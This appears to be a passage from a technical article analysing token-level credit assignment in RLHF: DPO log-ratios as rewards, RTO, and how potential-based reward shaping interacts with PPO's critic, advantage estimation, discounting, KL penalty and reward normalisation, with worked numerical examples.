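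The equivalence proof also does not show which division makes learning fastest. All members of the class have the same optimal policy, so neither this policy nor the preferences can be used to rank them. The class includes the sparse reward, which all these methods are meant to improve on. Learning speed depends on sampling noise, the critic's errors and the prefixes the policy visits, and none of these appears in the proof.

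### Trained policies are not exactly optimal

For any policy, the log-ratios sum to β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the policy's implicit score. This score equals R(x,y) − β log Z(x) only if the policy is optimal for R. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Finite data and incomplete training add further errors.

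A small error in the DPO model can change which response scores highest. Suppose DPO learned the example correctly except that, after b, the model writes a with probability 0.45 instead of 0.73. The implicit scores of ba and bb are then 0.38 + log 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.38 + log 1.1 = 0.48. A new policy trained on these log-ratios alone would favor bb, although the reward model scores bb a point lower than ba. A reward model trained on the same comparisons also makes errors, so the two scores can disagree even when both fit the data about equally well.

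The evidence that trained log-ratios credit the right tokens consists mostly of examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted errors into correct summaries. In one summary, they changed a salary to "250k" and the job to a management position, and the log-ratios identified both changes. They show three such examples but don't measure how often the log-ratios identify errors.

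They also searched for summaries that the trained policy considers highly probable. At the optimum, this is equivalent to searching for a high score with the KL penalty included. Keeping five candidate texts at each step of the search raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, as one would expect if a more thorough search exploits errors in the implicit score.

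The division of credit among tokens also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their log-ratios at successive stages of a DPO run. The ranking moved closer to that of the final model, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens remained limited. Stopping training earlier may therefore emphasise different tokens.

The sign of a log-ratio also doesn't reliably show whether a token is good. Averaged over next tokens sampled from the reference model, r̂ₜ equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. This average is zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. For the first token of the example, it is (−0.62 + 0.38)/2 = −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues use this relationship to explain why the implicit scores of preferred and rejected responses can both fall during DPO training while the gap between them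 widens.

### RTO adds a second score

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, turn the log-ratios into rewards for PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model π_dpo with DPO. PPO then trains a policy π, starting from the reference model. In the version revised in 2025, token t receives

β₁ log [ π_dpo(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) ] − β₂ log [ π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) ],

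and the last token also receives β₃R(x,y), where R comes from an ordinary reward model. The second term is the KL penalty. The β₃ term is easy to overlook: *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) describes RTO as replacing the sparse final reward, although its own formula for RTO includes the term.

Leaving out the KL penalty, the return is

β₁ log [ π_dpo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β₃R(x,y).

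This is a return with two scorers, like the one with a separate process reward model. In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues trained π_dpo with β = 0.1 and set β₁ to 0.05 and β₃ to 1, so the return is the reward model's score plus half the implicit score. If π_dpo were exactly optimal for R, this would be 1.5R(x,y) − 0.05 log Z(x). RTO would then count the score one and a half times, and the effective KL penalty would fall by a third. (The PPO code also normalises rewards, which may change these proportions.)

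In practice, the implicit score is a second objective with its own errors. On the example tree, aa would overtake ba if its implicit score were more than 2 points higher than ba's. Neither guarantee rules this out, because the log-ratios give each leaf a potential of β₁ log [π_dpo(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which varies between responses. Zhong and colleagues include the reward model's score to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. Their reason is plausible, since errors in the log-ratios can accumulate from token to token.

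When a tool inserts random text, the sum of the log-ratios in their derivation includes an extra term, the average of V* over the tool's possible outputs minus V* after the actual output. The sum is then correct up to the offset only on average, as in the coin-flip example.

One of the paper's variants, RS-PPO, meets the standard guarantee. It subtracts the sum of the DPO log-ratios, weighted by β₁, from the last token's reward. The potential at a prefix is then the sum of the weighted log-ratios so far, and it returns to zero at the leaf. The return is therefore exactly R(x,y), however inaccurate π_dpo is.

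### Results and sample efficiency

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested it on two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO, sparse reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |
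| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO leads PPO by 7.5 and 4.1 points, but the two runs differ in more than the token rewards. PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO one with 1 billion, and each run initialized its critic from its reward model. The learning rates also differed. The smaller reward model is more likely to have hurt RTO than helped it, but the effect of the smaller critic is hard to predict.

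The variants give better evidence about credit assignment. Moving all of RTO's rewards to the last token leaves every return unchanged but lowers the results by 5.9 and 7.2 points. RS-PPO, which removes the implicit score from the return, does about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the log-ratios help mainly as reward shaping, not by changing the total reward. These figures support that conclusion, although the tables give no margins of error. The test still needs a run with the 1-billion-parameter reward model and a sparse reward, which would have the same return as RS-PPO.

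On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred RTO's output to PPO's in 67% of 100 comparisons and to DPO's in 61%. PPO was a weak opponent here, because it lost 59% of its comparisons with the model from before preference training. The listed settings for this task omit β₃ and set β₁ to 0.1, the same as DPO's β, and the initial KL weight to 0.05. With these settings, an exact π_dpo and a constant KL weight, RTO's optimum would be the policy that DPO would find with half its β. Part of the lead over DPO may therefore come from a weaker KL penalty. The comparison between RTO and its delayed-reward version avoids this problem, because both use the same weights, and RTO also won 67% of those comparisons.

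Zhong and colleagues report that RTO matches PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data and keeps improving after PPO levels off. They trained both methods on fractions of the dataset but do not say whether they also reduced the preference data for the DPO model. If they did not reduce it, the saving applies only to the reinforcement learning stage.

The paper connects this result to Proposition 3.2, which concerns how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. With A possible tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only sequence scores may need Aᴴ attempts. The proposition sets each token's reward to the logarithm of its probability under a strong language model and assumes that some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ). A learner that sees these token rewards needs at most A^(ξ+1) attempts, or Aᴴ if that is smaller. With two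 tokens, length 3 and ξ = 1, the number falls from 8 to 4.

The saving depends on these rewards being log-probabilities, which are never positive. Once a prefix's total falls below the threshold, no continuation can raise it, so the learner can discard the whole branch. Return equivalence alone does not allow this, because the sparse reward has the same total but gives no information before the last token. RTO's log-ratios can be positive, like the 0.38 for a first b in the example, so a low running total does not rule out a high final one. The paper's other guarantee, Theorem 4.2, covers an idealised version of RTO that fits a linear token reward to preferences and deliberately underestimates it where data are scarce. The evidence that the practical method, which combines DPO with PPO, learns faster is therefore experimental.

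## What the guarantees mean inside PPO: critic, discount and KL penalty

Both guarantees compare policies by their expected returns. A training run instead improves one policy in small steps, using estimates from a limited number of responses. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used in most of the experiments so far, relies on a critic for these estimates. A valid potential (a fixed function of the prefix that is zero at every leaf) appears in several places in the calculation and often cancels out.

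### One update

PPO repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses.
2. Each token receives its reward rₜ, which usually includes the KL charge −β log [π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)].
3. The critic's predictions V(s) help to convert the rewards into an advantage for each token.
4. The optimiser makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within a limit on how far one update may go. It then fits the critic to the new rewards.

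For step 3, PPO normally uses a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated walking robots. It starts from the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

where V is zero at a leaf. The error is positive if the token turned out better than the critic predicted. The advantage adds up this error and the later ones, with falling weights:

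Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … + (γλ)ⁿ⁻ᵗδₙ.

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward-to-go minus V(sₜ₋₁). Lower values reduce noise but let errors in the critic bias the estimate. In the robot experiments, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 did badly.

### When the critic has adjusted

Shaping adds γΦ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁) to each reward, which lowers the expected reward-to-go from every prefix s by Φ(s). A critic that has learned this predicts V(s) − Φ(s). The one-step error is then

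rₜ + γΦ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁) + γ(V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)) − (V(sₜ₋₁) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)) = δₜ.

Every potential cancels, so the errors and advantages are the same as before for any λ, and shaping adds no information in this exact case. The cancellation holds at the last token only if the leaf potential is zero, because PPO sets the critic's value at the leaf to zero whatever Φ is. Hindsight rewards do not cancel this way, because no function of the prefix can offset them.

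However, PPO computes the advantages before it updates the critic, so a newly introduced potential meets a critic that has not adjusted. Each error then contains the full shaping term, and the advantage changes by the (γλ)-weighted sum of the shaping terms from token t onward. Collecting the terms for each prefix gives

change in Âₜ = −Φ(sₜ₋₁) + γ(1 − λ) · [ Φ(sₜ) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₁) + … + (γλ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) ].

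In the four-response tree, let the policy choose each token with probability ½ and let the critic be exact for the sparse reward, with values of 2 at the prompt, 1.5 at a and 2.5 at b. The potential equals the misleading prefix scores 1, 4 and 1, and there is no discount or KL charge. The one-step errors are:

| Token | Sparse reward | Shaped reward, adjusted critic | Shaped reward, old critic |
|---|---|---|---|
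| a as first token | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| b as first token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a after a | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| b after a | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| a after b | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| b after b | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the old critic, the first token's average advantage is 2.5 − 4λ for a and 0.5 − λ for b. At λ = 1 these are −1.5 and −0.5, so b correctly leads by 1. Below λ = ⅔, a has the larger advantage and training moves towards it. At λ = 0, each token's advantage includes only the shaping term from its own step, like the bonuses in *Rewarding Progress*, so a later loss cannot cancel an earlier gain.

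Long responses need a higher λ. If a token raises the prefix score and the score falls back k tokens later, the token's advantage still includes a fraction 1 − λᵏ of the rise. With λ = 0.95, this fraction is 40% after 10 tokens and over 99% after 100. Even with λ = 0.99, it is 63% after 100 tokens. The returns are exact throughout, and the error in the advantage lasts only until the critic adjusts, but the policy changes in the meantime.

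At λ = 1 only −Φ(sₜ₋₁) remains, which acts as a baseline and does not change the average gradient if the code gives every token equal weight. The PPO algorithm that Li and colleagues list for RED divides each response's sum by its length, so each token's weight depends on later tokens. If Φ(sₜ₋₁) is 4 and one token choice leads to a 20-token response and another to a 40-token response, the weighted extra terms are −0.2 and −0.1, which favours the longer response. An adjusted critic removes this effect too.

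### A head start for the critic

The cancellation also shows when shaping can help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns Q(s,a) and chooses actions by comparing them. One learner receives shaping rewards; the other doesn't, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. If both have the same experiences in the same order, they make the same change to their tables at every step.

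The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have been equal so far. The error in the shaped learner's next update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the reward. The other learner's error contains γΦ(s′) from its estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from its estimate for the current one, so the updates are equal again. At an end state there is no next estimate, so Φ must be zero there. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values gives each action the same probability in both. This includes the common rules, such as taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

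A similar equivalence holds in PPO, with the critic in place of the table. Suppose one run uses shaped rewards and a critic network that outputs V(s), while another uses unshaped rewards and the critic W(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). The one-step errors are identical by the same algebra. The target for V is lower than the target for W by Φ(s), so the prediction errors are also identical and both networks receive the same update. With the same random draws, the two runs therefore produce the same policy at every stage. A developer could leave the rewards alone and add the potential to the critic's output instead.

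A good potential is thus a good first guess for the critic. Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere and Φ equals the true expected scores, which are 2 at the start, 1.5 after a first a and 2.5 after a first b. The shaped reward is then −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b, which are the correct advantages. Under the sparse reward, the same untrained critic gives both tokens a one-step error of zero. Schulman and colleagues describe shaping as concentrating the delayed effect of an action in its immediate reward, which allows a lower λ to cut off noise from later steps.

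Developers often initialise the critic from the reward model, as Zhong and colleagues did, so V may start close to the prefix score u. If u is a good estimate of the expected score, this is a good starting point under the sparse reward. Under RED, the expected remaining reward is then near zero, so the critic should start near zero too. Starting RED's critic at u is equivalent to starting an unshaped critic at 2u. The result of comparing RED with the sparse reward can therefore depend on how the critic was initialised.

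Wiewiora's result also limits what Li and colleagues call dynamic reward initialisation, the idea that a prompt with a positive score encourages exploration. The prompt's score, u(s₀), enters only the first token's reward. Until the critic adjusts to it, the return from the first token will fall below the critic's prediction, so PPO will make whichever first token it sampled less probable. This could make the choice of first token more varied. But the reward-to-go of later tokens does not include u(s₀), and the effect on the first token disappears once the critic has learned the offset.

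Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning, because its effect depends on the initial Q-values it is added to. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal state values as the potential. Under this shaping, the best actions have a Q-value of zero and all others are negative. If all Q-values start at zero, a best action the learner has tried still ties with untried actions. The ideal initial value is just below zero but above the values of the inferior actions, so that the first success puts the best action ahead for good.

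### Discounting

With γ below 1, undiscounted differences of prefix scores, such as RED's, no longer cancel. In the discounted return, Φ(sₜ) enters with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when the model writes token t and leaves with weight γᵗ one token later. With zero potential at the leaf, the discounted shaping terms sum to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁) ].

The second part is a residue that depends on the response. Suppose γ is 0.99, the prompt's score is 0, and two responses have 100 tokens each. Response A scores 3, but its prefix score stays at 0 until the last token. Response B scores 2.5, and its prefix score is 2 from the first token until the last.

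| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted final score | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Residue | 0 | 1.26 |
| Discounted return with undiscounted differences | 1.11 | 2.18 |

B now has the higher return because most of its score arrives early. At γ = 0.999 the residue would be 0.19, too small to close the gap of about 0.45 between the discounted scores. The residue disappears at any discount if each token before the last receives γu(sₜ) − u(sₜ₋₁) and the last receives R(x,y) − u(sₙ₋₁).

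Redistributions without a potential have the same problem. Moving a positive score to earlier tokens raises its discounted value, and moving a negative one lowers it. With γ = 0.99 and 100 tokens, the sparse reward is worth 37% of the score at the start of the response, and equal shares are worth 63%. Under ABC, a score of 2 with all the attention on the first token would have a higher discounted value (2) than a score of 3 with all the attention on the last token (1.11). Plain return equivalence therefore does not ensure equal discounted returns. To make the discounted returns equal, a developer would have to multiply token t's share by γⁿ⁻ᵗ, which requires knowing the final length n.

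Whether the residue counts as an error depends on what the discount is for. If earlier reward is worth more, the shaping term must use the same γ as the return. Schulman and colleagues instead use γ to reduce noise in a problem whose true goal is the undiscounted sum. This fits text generation better, since a good answer is worth no less for ending later. Undiscounted differences in Φ then have the right total, and discounting their sum works like setting λ to γ without a discount. If Φ equals the policy's true expected score, later differences average to zero, so giving them less weight introduces no bias. If Φ is a poor estimate of that score, the discount gives less weight to later corrections, just as a low λ does. Setting γ to 1 and adjusting only λ avoids having to choose between these two interpretations of the discount.

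### The optimum under a KL penalty

Chan et al., Cao et al. and others rely on theorems about optimal policies that assume no KL penalty, but most RLHF runs use one. With the penalty, RED's offset cancels out of the probabilities of whole responses. A valid potential also leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged after every prefix.

Let V*(s) again be the optimal value of a prefix under the KL penalty, and let Q*(s,y) be the value once the policy has chosen y, leaving out the KL charge for y itself. They satisfy

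V*(s) = β log [ sum of π_ref(y|s) · exp(Q*(s,y)/β) over all tokens y ],

and the optimal policy writes y with probability π_ref(y|s) · exp((Q*(s,y) − V*(s))/β). Work backwards from the leaves, where Φ and V* are zero. If shaping lowers V* at each next prefix by its potential, then Q*(s,y) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s). This is the same for every token, so the formula lowers V*(s) by Φ(s) as well. The difference Q* − V* does not change, and neither does the policy.

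In the example tree, with β = 1 and a reference model that chooses each token with probability ½, V* is 1.62 at *a* and 2.62 at *b*. The shaping rewards for the first token are 3 for *a* and 0 for *b*, and the shaped values that follow are 1.62 − 4 = −2.38 and 2.62 − 1 = 1.62. The totals are 0.62 and 1.62. The total for *b* is still higher by 1, so the optimal policy still chooses *a* as the first token 27% of the time. Double counting does change the optimal policy, because it halves the effective penalty.

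The KL penalties do affect how much the potential helps the critic. The critic has to predict the score minus the remaining penalties, while prefix scores at best predict the score alone. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the penalties are zero. They grow as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the critic must learn them without help from the potential. Some implementations adjust the penalty coefficient β during training to keep the divergence near a target. A potential that speeds up early policy changes can then lead to a different β, so the runs with and without shaping no longer share an optimum.

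### Normalised rewards

Many PPO implementations rescale rewards using statistics from the whole batch, and an offset that is harmless for each prompt still changes those statistics. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with two responses each, scoring 1 and 3 for the first prompt and 11 and 13 for the second. The standard deviation of the four scores is 5.1, so after division by it, the better response to each prompt leads by 2/5.1 = 0.39. If RED subtracts prompt scores of 0 and 10, the returns are 1, 3, 1 and 3. Their standard deviation is 1, so the lead is still 2 after division.

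If the code adds the KL penalty after this step, the same β constrains the policy about five times as strongly under the sparse reward as under RED. Poor prompt scores have the opposite effect. With scores of 10 for the first prompt and 0 for the second, the standard deviation is 10 and the lead shrinks to 0.2. In both cases, the optimum under the penalty changes even though the potential is valid.

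Subtracting an average from every token's reward can do more damage, because the total subtracted grows with length. If responses average 100 tokens and a score of 3, the average token reward is 0.03, and subtracting it makes 50 extra tokens lower the return by 1.5 points. If each prompt has a score of 5, RED's returns average 3 − 5 = −2 and the average token reward is −0.02. Subtracting that makes 50 extra tokens raise the return by 1 point, so the prompt score has turned a length penalty into a bonus.

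A developer can avoid both problems by computing one scale factor from the sequence scores alone, applying it to both the scores and the potential, and not subtracting anything from individual token rewards. Normalising advantages instead of rewards is also safe once the critic has adjusted, because the advantages are then the same with and without shaping. Until the critic adjusts, the shaping terms increase the spread of the advantages, so dividing by that spread weakens every update.

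### Potentials that change during training

A potential may improve during training, for example when a developer retrains the scorer on new responses. The original proof assumes a fixed function. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the argument for changing potentials. They write the shaping term as

γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the learner arrived in the two states. The value added on arrival is therefore the value subtracted on departure, and the terms cancel even if the potential changes in between. The return falls by the potential of the starting state at the starting time, which no later action can affect.

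PPO usually meets this condition because the code scores a whole response at once with one version of the potential. The risk is greater in long conversations with tools, where the code may score each turn as it happens. If a prefix had a potential of 4 on arrival and the updated scorer gives it 3, shaping adds 4 and later subtracts only 3, which leaves an extra point in the return. Müller and Kudenko, whose learner reuses old experience, recompute all stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain the potential. This also meets the condition, because every stored step then uses the same version.

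The new potential at a prefix must not depend on how the response continued after it. If the code retrains the scorer on a batch's outcomes before scoring that batch, the potential contains information about later tokens. The return is still correct, but the rewards become hindsight rewards.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the guarantee with potentials that never converge. Their learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the learner entered it. In another, the random values tended to be higher in states further from the goal. In both versions the learner found the 41-step route, though later than without shaping.

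They also prove that Wiewiora's equivalence fails for changing potentials, because an initial table of values cannot account for later changes. In PPO, changing Φ immediately changes the equivalent unshaped critic, W = V + Φ, without any training of V. This can make W less accurate even when the new potential is better. Suppose the potential at a was 4 and the critic has learned to output V = −2.5, so W has the correct value of 1.5. If the developer replaces the 4 with a perfect potential of 1.5, W becomes −1 and stays wrong until V adjusts.

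This supports the advice in *Length Value Model* to train the potential first and then freeze it. The paper also blocks gradients through the potential, so that the optimiser cannot raise the shaping reward by altering the potential. It includes no reinforcement learning experiments, so how well a frozen length model would work as a potential is still unknown.

### The same optimum, a different run

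Shaping is useful only because it can change a training run. The policy at each stage of training determines which responses the model samples, and therefore what it learns next. In the example tree, a few updates with a low λ and an old critic make b less likely as the first token. The model then samples ba less often, so it has fewer chances to learn that ba scores highest.

Initial Q-values can strongly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in goal-finding tasks, the time to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the Q-values start below their optimal level. With optimistic initial values and deterministic transitions, it grows only polynomially. Because shaping is equivalent to choosing initial values, a badly chosen potential can cause the exponential growth. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline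 Data* (2025) cites later findings that, for learners that mostly take the action with the highest estimated value, learning speed depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potential.

The final policy can differ as well. Devlin and Kudenko had two learners play a coordination game in which the first player can choose a safe payoff of 5. Otherwise, the game pays 10 if both players pick the same action and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the pairs learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time and mostly settled for the safe payoff. With random potentials, which contained no useful information about the game, they learned it more often because the disturbance changed what they explored. Every pair still ended in one of the game's original equilibria, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so the guarantee for several learners held even though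 the typical result changed.

A language model trained alone can also settle on a policy that no small change improves, and developers usually stop training well before convergence. RED's measured gains over the sparse reward are differences between such unfinished runs, so neither guarantee implies them or rules out a loss. To find out whether a prefix score is useful, a developer has to compare runs with the same critic initialisation, effective KL penalty and reward scale.
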